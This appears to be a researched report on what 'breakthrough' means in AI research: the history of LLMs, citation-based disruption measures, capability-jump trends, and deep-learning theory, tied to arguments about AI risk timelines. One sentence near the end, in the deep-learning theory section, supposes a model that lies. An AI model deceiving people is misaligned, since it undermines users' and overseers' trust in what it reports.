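# What counts as a scientific breakthrough in AI research, and how the answer affects risk assessment

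## How language models are built, and the argument about their importance

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, an unfinished document or a few lines of code, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. AI researchers disagree about whether these models are a scientific breakthrough or mainly a feat of engineering, in which companies applied fairly old ideas on an enormous scale. Many people also draw conclusions about danger from their answer. They reason that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary) still needs a breakthrough, it is far off and the risk from it is low.

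### From neural networks to reasoning models

Scott Alexander's post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rough list of the landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training from human feedback in 2022, and long written-out reasoning in 2024.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the result to the next layer. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure the error and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many thousands of times. Deep learning is the same procedure applied to networks with many layers.

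A language model's training examples are ordinary text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common tokenizer, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Since the text supplies the right answer, nobody has to label it by hand, and developers can train on text from across the internet. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and OpenAI applied it to the transformer in 2018.

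Loss is the measure of error in pretraining. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

so a model that always gave the true next token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, who is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and considers it good enough to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

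Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Every token of training text has to pass through the network, so training compute grows with both the size of the network and the amount of text.

The transformer is the network design behind all of today's large language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent: they read a sentence one word at a time and squeezed everything so far into a hidden state of fixed size, which lost information over long stretches and prevented computers from working on all the words at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept only a component called attention, which others had already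 used alongside it:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. Dividing the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, this lets the numbers that represent "bat" lose their animal features when "baseball" occurs earlier in the passage.

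All of this runs in parallel, which saved a lot of compute. The larger of the two translation models took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or three and a half days on eight graphics processors. On English to French, it scored slightly higher than a combination of several earlier networks that had used about fifty times as much compute.

The largest transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion by early 2020, and then OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training, but the result was more unusual. Earlier models needed thousands of labelled examples and further training for each new task, whereas GPT-3 could often perform a new task after being given a handful of examples in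 its input, with no change to its parameters. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several, the best result anyone had reported under those conditions. It still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

A model that only continues text does not reliably do what a user asks, and making it bigger does not fix this by itself. In 2022 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that researchers had developed in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and a second network learned to predict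 the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

The latest landmark on Alexander's list uses reinforcement learning for a different purpose. OpenAI brought out the first such reasoning models in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the training program made a pretrained model attempt each problem 16 times, and rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for the right format. Nobody showed the model how to reason at this stage. The program compared each attempt with the others in its group:

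advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over about 10,000 training steps, the model wrote out longer reasoning, checked earlier steps more often, and started over more often. Its score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method depends on answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

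This stage of training doesn't change pretraining loss, so two models can have the same loss and very different abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Progress in pretraining has also sped up. OpenAI has published losses for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since early 2026 this loss has been falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025.

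### What the models can do in December 2026

Developers now mostly run language models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use other software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks in March. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests had almost run out of hard enough tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and AI has helped to solve famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) describes the computer-checked proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just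 solved math's most famous problem*.

Models lag on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday office work is also messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark trends were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

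### The argument and its mirror

Alexander describes the argument from a missing breakthrough as a popular objection to concern about AI. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Language models are a feat of engineering and not a fundamental advance.
2. General AI needs fundamental advances.
3. Such advances are distant, or at least nobody can predict when they will come.
4. So the risk from general AI is low for now.

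The first premise is more important than it may seem. Without it, someone could agree that general AI needs a fundamental advance but say that the advance has already happened, in 2017, 2020 or 2024.

Many people accept part of this argument without the rest. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) come close to the first two premises in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theories about language models. They describe "monumental engineering successes" alongside a theoretical understanding that is still "nascent", and they hold that AGI will require continuous theoretical research as much as engineering. They also point to long gaps between theory and application, such as the 40 years from Einstein's equation for mass and energy to the atomic bomb, and the 33 from a 1989 theorem on what neural networks can represent to ChatGPT. A defender of the third premise could use those figures, but Gan and colleagues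 draw no conclusion about risk from them. Alexander names two prominent sceptics about language models, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. On his account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. These views commit both men to a version of the second premise, but not to the fourth line.

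The mirror argument starts from the opposite claim and has the same shape:

1. Language models already contain the essential ideas.
2. General AI needs nothing fundamentally new, only more compute, more data and steady refinement.
3. Companies are supplying all of these quickly, so general AI is near.
4. So the risk is pressing.

Each argument goes from a claim about breakthroughs to a date for general AI, and from that date to a level of risk. Someone can therefore reject both arguments. Alexander, for instance, accepts that general AI needs something new but denies that this makes it distant.

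Both arguments also work only if "breakthrough" keeps the same meaning throughout, and in the technical literature it often does not. DeepSeek's researchers call language models "recent breakthroughs" because they perform well on reasoning tasks, while Gan and colleagues use the word for a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from the mixture of its training data. Gan and colleagues' survey also calls language models a "profound paradigm shift" but treats the science behind them as immature, so a reader could quote it to support the first premise of either argument.

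The conclusion of the sceptical argument does not follow if "fundamental advance" changes meaning between premises. A reader might accept premise 1, that language models did not bring a fundamental advance, by taking the term to mean a theory that explains why the models work. They might then accept premise 2, that general AI needs a fundamental advance, while thinking of a missing technique, such as a way for a model to go on learning after its training ends, and accept premise 3 while thinking of Einstein. But a missing technique may not take as long to find as a missing theory. If the term keeps one meaning throughout, the argument is valid, but some of the premises become harder to accept. If it means a theory, premise 2 implies that nobody can build general AI before someone explains it. If it means a technique, premise 1 implies that neither the transformer nor reinforcement learning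 on reasoning was a fundamental advance.

The opposite argument, that an early date is likely because nothing fundamentally new is needed, has the same weakness. If "nothing fundamentally new" means no new theory, several more inventions on the scale of the transformer may still be needed, and they might take years to find. The argument leads directly to an early date only if the phrase means no important new technique.

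This report therefore separates the meanings of "breakthrough" first. It then compares premise 1 with the evidence on how well anyone understands language models, on scaling laws and how much progress comes from new ideas, and on emergent abilities. Premise 2 depends on whether general AI still needs a breakthrough, and premise 3 on whether anyone can forecast one. For the step to line 4, the report covers how a missing breakthrough changes the risk, followed by the laws and company policies that need a working definition of a leap in capability.

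## Four meanings of "breakthrough"

Four senses of "breakthrough" matter to the argument:

- An explanatory advance is a new theory that explains why something works and predicts what will happen in untested cases.
- A disruptive advance is work that replaces a field's earlier methods and questions.
- A capability jump is performance well above the earlier trend, whatever caused it.
- An enabling method is a technique that makes further gains possible, whether or not anyone can explain it.

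The same piece of work can be a breakthrough in one sense and not in another. In 1976 the biochemist Marion Bradford published a quick way to measure how much protein a sample contains. His paper is still among the most cited in molecular biology. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) attributes this to the method's usefulness and the lack of a replacement. Bradford's technique is an enabling method, though it came with no new theory of how proteins work.

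An explanatory advance has to both explain and predict. A formula fitted to past results can predict the next result without giving any reason for it, and an explanation can fail to predict anything. *Paradigms All The Way Down*, Scott Alexander's review of the philosophy of science on Slate Star Codex, recalls the foolish doctor in a Molière play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". Saying that large language models do better because scale makes them better explains about as little.

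Whether a technique is an enabling method depends on later work, so nobody can be sure when it is published. It also depends on what people would have done without it. If a different technique would have worked just as well a year later, the original made little difference in the long run.

### Replacing a field's methods and questions

The disruptive sense goes back to historian of science Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the shared methods, model solutions and problems within which a field works. In AI today, the paradigm is usually training large neural networks on text. In ordinary periods, which Kuhn called normal science, the paradigm supplies the puzzles that scientists try to solve, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Over time, they find anomalies, or results that don't fit the paradigm.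 If anomalies accumulate and a rival paradigm resolves enough of them, researchers gradually switch to it, in what Kuhn called a scientific revolution.

One experiment rarely settles which theory is right. If the Earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Early astronomers saw no shift, which favoured the old view that the Earth stands still. The followers of Copernicus had to suppose that the stars were far more distant than anyone had thought. They were right, but at the time this could easily have looked like an excuse.

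A new paradigm can also change what counts as a problem. Lavoisier's theory of combustion explained that some substances gain weight when they burn because they take up oxygen from the air. But Slate Star Codex notes that most seventeenth-century chemists had not thought the extra weight needed explaining. Reactions could change a substance's colour and texture, so they saw no reason why its weight should not change too.

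Some replacements change more than others. The transformer replaced recurrent networks, but both are neural networks with many layers, and engineers train them in much the same way. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander arranges the landmarks of AI as a family tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of general AI and today's language models will turn out to be. Someone who says that general AI needs a new paradigm might mean a replacement for the transformer, for deep learning or for neural networks altogether.

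Kuhn worked from historical cases, and revolutions of his kind are hard to count. Citations offer a rough substitute. If a new work replaces its predecessors, later authors should cite it and stop citing what it built on. If it extends them, later authors should cite both. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, turned this idea into the CD index, which they designed for patents and others have since applied to scientific papers:

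CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 600, 200 and 200, the score is (600 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.4.

The index runs from −1 to +1, and 0.4 is very high. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, revisited a survey in which 20 scientists had named disruptive papers in their fields. Those papers averaged 0.21, a score in the top 1% of all papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while a 1999 paper from the Human Genome Project, with a similar number of citations, scores −0.017.

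The index measures the direction of a work's effect but not its size. Counts of 6, 2 and 2 also give 0.4, with only ten papers in total. Funk and Owen-Smith proposed a second version that takes size into account. A famous predecessor also pulls the score towards zero. If R in the example were 8,000 instead of 200, the score would drop to about 0.05, even though just as many papers would cite the new work. Papers usually have such a predecessor. Lin and colleagues found that, among papers with at least ten citations, the most-cited reference typically has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. They conclude that the index in effect measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference.

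Researchers also disagree about whether long reference lists bias the score. The more works a paper cites, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them, which raises both B and R. Huang and Xie (2026) found in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that average scores fall steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, then level off near zero. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) attributes a decline in scores over time to the growth of reference lists.

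By contrast, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) compared 9.4 million articles and found no consistent effect of reference-list length among teams of the same size. It also criticises Huang and Xie's alternative index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The alternative has a real weakness, because it gives +0.61 to a Nobel-winning experiment on very cold gases that mainly extended an earlier discovery, whereas the original index gives −0.55. But Huang and Xie found the same dependence on list length in randomised citation networks, which contain no information about disruption, so it is unsafe to compare papers whose reference lists differ greatly in length.

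A high score may not mean that a work displaced anything. The transformer paper, for example, uses layer normalization and cites the paper that introduced it, without discussing the research around it. The CD index treats a citation like this as a sign of disruption. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, estimate that about 74% of the citations that count towards F are isolated in this way, which usually indicates that a component is being reused. Many works with high scores may therefore be enabling methods that displaced very little. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) goes further, arguing that the index shows only a "bibliographic shift", which can have many causes.

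The citation evidence on the transformer paper itself is poor. Li and colleagues give it a score of 0.46 and say that it displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) could not score the paper because OpenAlex, the database both teams used, splits it into several records. The study also found that three versions of the index stayed near zero while transformers took over. BERT, an influential transformer model from Google, scored −0.06.

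It is much clearer that transformers took over language processing. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues had a language model sort the abstracts of language-processing papers by method, and checked a sample against human readers. Recurrent networks fell from 43% of the papers in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%. Reliance on recurrent networks had peaked in early 2016, so the move away from them was under way more than a year before the transformer paper appeared.

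Computer science as a whole also became more concentrated. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) analyzed 7.18 million papers and found that a measure of how unequally they use different keywords was flat until 2017 and then rose by 27% in eight years. Kuhn would expect this when a field settles on a paradigm, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the transformer caused it.

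Citation data don't support the view that a new method cannot overturn a field. A sceptic might infer that view from Kuhn's best-known examples, which are changes of theory. Among highly cited papers, however, Li and colleagues found an average score of 0.032 for new methods and 0.013 for new theories. Both figures are small, and some of the gap may arise because researchers reuse methods as components.

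### Progress ahead of schedule

For a capability jump, the important comparison is with the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept updating until 2020, looked for jumps in the history of technology and expressed each as a number of years:

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to stand well outside it.

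Across 38 trends, the group found ten events that produced robust jumps of at least 100 years. They included the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb, which released so much more energy for its weight than earlier explosives that it was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. On average, large robust jumps made up 14% of the progress in a trend. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

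The two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. Neither had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, a deep neural network, won the image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, so it has a good claim to be both a disruptive advance and an enabling method. But the contest had only two years of earlier data, which is very little to draw a trend from.

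The size of a jump depends on what is measured and how the trend is drawn. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit weight, but not clearly ahead in cost. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic curve fits the earlier data better.

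The thresholds also suit slow technologies better than fast ones. If an AI system's score doubles every six months, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about a million. A jump of one or two years could matter a lot in AI and still fall far below AI Impacts' lowest threshold. Giving the size of the jump in years, and the measure used, is more useful than saying only whether a jump occurred.

An enabling method may speed up later progress instead of causing a jump. After the invention of the printing press, the time book production took to double fell from 104 years to 43. Sometimes there is both a jump and faster progress afterwards. In 1987 a new superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, worked at a temperature that the earlier trend would have taken another 140 years to reach. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 before.

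### Six hard cases

Work in two of the cases below earned Nobel Prizes in 2024. The physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning" with neural networks. Half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. David Baker received the other half for using computers to design new proteins.

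| Case | Explanatory advance | Disruptive advance | Capability jump | Enabling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | No. It came with no theory of why it works so well. | Yes. It replaced recurrent networks in most language research. | Small in translation quality, larger in training cost. | Yes. All of today's large language models use it. |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No. No theory had predicted that it would learn tasks from examples. | Yes, after a delay. One general model took over from many specialised ones. | Mixed. Its loss was on trend, but its skill at new tasks surprised most observers. | Yes. OpenAI built its instruction-following models on it. |
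| ChatGPT (2022) | No. It was a product. | Partly. It changed companies' plans more than researchers' methods. | Small, compared with OpenAI's previous models. | No. The training method already existed. |
| Reasoning models (2024) | No. The training works without a theory of reasoning. | Partly. It adds a stage to pretraining and does not replace it. | Probably, in mathematics. Other tasks are less clear. | Yes. It turns extra compute into better answers. |
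| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | No. It predicts the final shape but does not explain how a protein folds. | Yes, for prediction. Laboratories still measure structures directly. | Yes. It won a blind contest by a wide margin. | Yes. Biologists start from its predictions. |
| Hopfield's and Hinton's networks (1980s) | Partly. Physics explains how Hopfield's network recalls a pattern, but not why modern networks work. | Partly. They helped to revive neural networks, which took over much later. | No. The networks were small. | Yes. The prize committee gave this as its reason. |

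None of the six is a clear explanatory advance, but five are enabling methods, so sceptics and believers can both feel that the record supports them. Sceptics can require a breakthrough to be a theory and find none in language model research, while believers can count the transformer, GPT-3 and reasoning models because all three made further gains possible.

The Nobel Prizes for AI-related work are good evidence that the work was important, but they don't show which kind of breakthrough it was. The physics prize was for enabling work done decades before the first large language model, and the chemistry prize was for better prediction and design. A Nobel Prize also doesn't imply that the work displaced earlier work. Lin, Yang and Wu scored 511 prize-winning papers on the CD index, and 21% were below zero, meaning that later authors mostly cited them together with earlier work.

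Enabling work also leads to disputes about credit, because many people can claim a share in it. According to Li and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter, has complained that deep learning's pioneers, himself included, were "denied adequate recognition".

Everyday usage differs most from the four senses in the case of ChatGPT. Almost everyone remembers it as a breakthrough, but the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, describes it as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. Gwern had predicted in 2022 that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to release such models directly to users. ChatGPT's popularity then caused what he calls a "Sputnik moment". Google merged its two AI laboratories and set them to work on a competitor, which, by his account,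 ended their research on a general-purpose agent called Gato. ChatGPT therefore changed what some researchers worked on, but through its effect on managers. People were surprised mostly by how many others wanted to use it, so their surprise is poor evidence of a sudden gain in ability.

Reasoning models are a less certain example of a capability jump than their test scores suggest. DeepSeek measured its large gain in competition mathematics by comparing one model before and after training. This shows that the method works, but a capability jump would also require the best models of the time to be well ahead of the earlier trend. Whether they were could differ between competition mathematics and ordinary office work.

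### GPT-3 and hindsight

Opinions of GPT-3 changed after its release. When OpenAI published the paper in May 2020, Gwern writes, most researchers scoffed at the waste of training a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on standard tests. One response was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Half a year later, people had been trying the model for months, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected it. By 2022 the complaint was that anyone could get better results from a bigger model, so GPT-3 was "just" engineering.

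GPT-3 stayed the same, but its critics changed what they meant by "breakthrough". In 2020 they meant a jump in capability, and they looked for it in benchmark scores. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that those scores missed a leap in quality that was obvious to anyone who used the model. By 2022 few people doubted the model's capability, and the critics meant a new idea instead. GPT-3 had little that was new in that sense, since its design dated from 2018.

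Expectations had changed too. In early 2020 nobody knew whether larger models would keep improving. Even Gwern, who strongly favours scaling, had suspected that the gains were already tapering off and that models much larger than 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its performance still followed the trend from smaller models. Once everyone had seen this, extending the trend looked trivial.

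Gwern's history is partisan, and he offers no survey to show how many researchers held each view. Calling GPT-3 mere engineering is also partly fair, because OpenAI had mainly scaled up an existing design, and earlier fitted curves had predicted the fall in loss. But the label is wrong if it implies that people knew what they would get, because those curves did not predict that the model would learn new tasks from a few examples.

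AI Impacts' method partly protects against this kind of hindsight because it compares each result only with a trend drawn from earlier data. It works best if someone writes down the trend and the measure before the result comes in.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Separating the senses may seem to leave nothing to argue about. If one person calls GPT-3 a breakthrough because of what it could do, and another disagrees because nobody could explain it, they may agree on every fact about GPT-3 and could drop the word without losing anything.

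For many arguments this is correct. But people use the word to draw conclusions about what will happen next, and the four senses support different predictions:

- If language models rest on an explanatory advance, researchers should be able to say before training a new model which abilities it will have and where it will fail.
- If they are a disruptive advance, researchers and funding should keep moving away from older methods. This says little about how good the models will become.
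- If they are a capability jump, forecasts based on the earlier trend will be too low. The jump may still be a one-off: for about forty years after the *Great Eastern*, nobody built a larger ship.
- If they contain an enabling method, other developers who adopt it should make further gains, including gains that its inventors did not plan.

These predictions can fail separately, so evidence for a breakthrough in one sense doesn't establish a breakthrough in another. If a sceptic shows that nobody has a good theory of language models, that is a reason to expect surprises but not slow progress, because a method can keep producing gains for decades without a theory. A believer can show that old forecasts were too low by pointing out that GPT-3 or a reasoning model was far ahead of the trend, but would need separate evidence that the same method will keep working.

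Even two people who agree that "breakthrough" means a capability jump can disagree about whether reasoning models were one, because they draw the earlier trend differently or care about different tasks. More data could settle that dispute, but it won't settle one between someone who wants a theory and someone who wants a working method.

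## How far anyone understands why language models work

Engineers know how to build language models, but that is different from understanding them. It is also different from using them to understand something else, such as how people use language or how the mind works.

People who could build older machines usually understood both the task the machine performed and how the machine worked. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, points out that someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, and someone who can build a mechanical calculator understands arithmetic. But engineers have built chatbots without learning much about how human language works, and they can explain only a small part of how the chatbots work.

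### What counts as understanding

The philosopher David Freeborn proposes a definition of understanding that suits this case in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). Under his definition, understanding a property of a system requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in the system, stable rules that connect the model to the system, and reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts the data clearly better than chance.

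On this definition, understanding comes in degrees. A list of last year's high tides provides no understanding. Someone who notices that high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart can predict next week's. Newton's theory of gravity goes further, because it connects the tides to the Moon and explains falling objects with the same law. Freeborn's ideal of scientific understanding, which is close to this last case, uses the variables that matter in the system itself, traces behaviour to more basic parts, and covers many cases with a few principles. He wrote the definition to ask whether neural networks understand anything, but it applies equally well to the people who study them.

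Older theories of learning did badly by this standard. They implied that a network with more parameters than training examples could memorise every example and would then do poorly on new ones. In 2017, as Freeborn recounts, researchers showed that modern networks can indeed memorise a set of images with random labels perfectly. But contrary to the older theories, the same networks still do well on new images when they are trained with real labels.

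### Alchemy and steam engines

Researchers argued publicly about the lack of theory in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at a machine learning conference that the field had become "alchemy", because its methods often worked but nobody could say why. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that working devices have often come before the theory that explains them.

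Even researchers who are optimistic about theory accept Rahimi's description. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the training and use of large models "more alchemy than science". They also accept LeCun's history. Steam engines helped prompt thermodynamics, and early airplanes, which inventors developed by trial and error and by imitating nature, helped prompt aerodynamics.

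The history of the steam engine supports LeCun. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of engine efficiency until 1824. That engineers made more than a century of progress without such a theory weakens the sceptical argument, if its second premise means that nobody can build general AI before someone explains intelligence.

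But Carnot's theory added something that the engineers did not have. In its modern form, it sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures in kelvin. An engine that takes in heat at 373 K (the boiling point of water) and releases it at 293 K can never exceed about 21%, however cleverly someone designs it. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can measure how loss falls as models grow, but nobody has derived from basic principles how far better models of this kind can get.

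The flight analogy is less helpful. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who compare the state of AI to understanding aviation at the Wright brothers' level while routinely flying 747s. Nobody in aviation was ever in that position. The Wright brothers measured the lift of model wings in a wind tunnel, so they had more than trial and error to go on, and the designers of later airliners relied heavily on aerodynamics. We therefore can't use the history of flight to judge how far practice can get ahead of theory, or what happens when it does.

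Both analogies are also to inventions that succeeded. Alchemists had working recipes too, for dyes and metals, but no improvement to those recipes could have turned lead into gold, because chemical reactions can't change one element into another. Someone who thinks language models will never become general AI can compare them to the alchemists' recipes, and nothing in the history of steam engines rules this out.

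### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of how neural networks learn is already taking shape. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how things move. They want it to predict broad features of training, such as how fast loss falls, rather than the path of every parameter. A neural network is in some ways easier to study than a gas or a planet, because researchers know the exact rule that changes each parameter and can record every step. It is still difficult to study because billions of parameters interact.

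Their first line of evidence is that mathematicians can fully solve some simplified networks. If someone removes the non-linear rule from every unit, the network becomes a product of matrices:

f(x) = W_L × … × W₂ × W₁ × x

For some simplified networks, researchers can calculate how training will go. These networks learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so the simplified case seems to capture something real about how they learn.

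The second is that very large networks are simpler to describe if one treats them as infinite. Physicists do the same with gases. The ideal gas law assumes an infinite number of particles but works well for the air in a room. In a network with infinitely many units in each layer, the internal representations either hardly change during training or adapt to the data, depending on how the designer scales the final layer. Real networks show both kinds of behaviour.

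Simple laws that hold across many experiments are the third. The best known are scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and compute. Another concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Imagine the loss as a valley whose floor is at x = 0 and whose sides have curvature λ. One step of the simplest training method gives

new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ) × old x

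If λ is greater than 2/η, the number in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the floor and lands further from it than the last, and training should go out of control. In experiments on image classifiers, however, the curvature rises to about 2/η and stays there. Later work explained that it stops rising because the overshooting itself pushes the network towards flatter parts of the landscape. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

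Fourth, theorists can predict how some settings chosen before training should change with network size. Fifth, networks with different designs often end up similar. Two kinds of image generator, for example, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models, although a 2026 study found that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

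This is good evidence that a theory of training is possible, but much of it comes from simplified networks or small image classifiers. None of it lets researchers predict which tasks a new language model will be able to do. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that it is still unclear why Adam, a standard training method, works better than simpler ones for large language models. Gan and colleagues add that no single framework covers the behaviour that seems to appear only in larger models, such as learning a task from examples in the input.

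Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that more physicists and mathematicians now study it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another is that theorists study toy models. They reply that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole. They expect to need several levels of explanation, with learning mechanics as the physics, the study of a trained network's parts as the biology, and the study of its abilities and goals as the psychology.

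The last reply is helpful because a complete physics of training might still not explain why a model lies. It also implies that success at one level of explanation can't settle a dispute about another.

Another objection is that AI will explain deep learning before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve the theory, and they expected human experts to stay involved. That prediction now looks less safe, since AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But a proof has a precise target and can be checked by computer, whereas deep learning theorists must also decide which quantities are worth explaining.

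### Predicting the right learning rate

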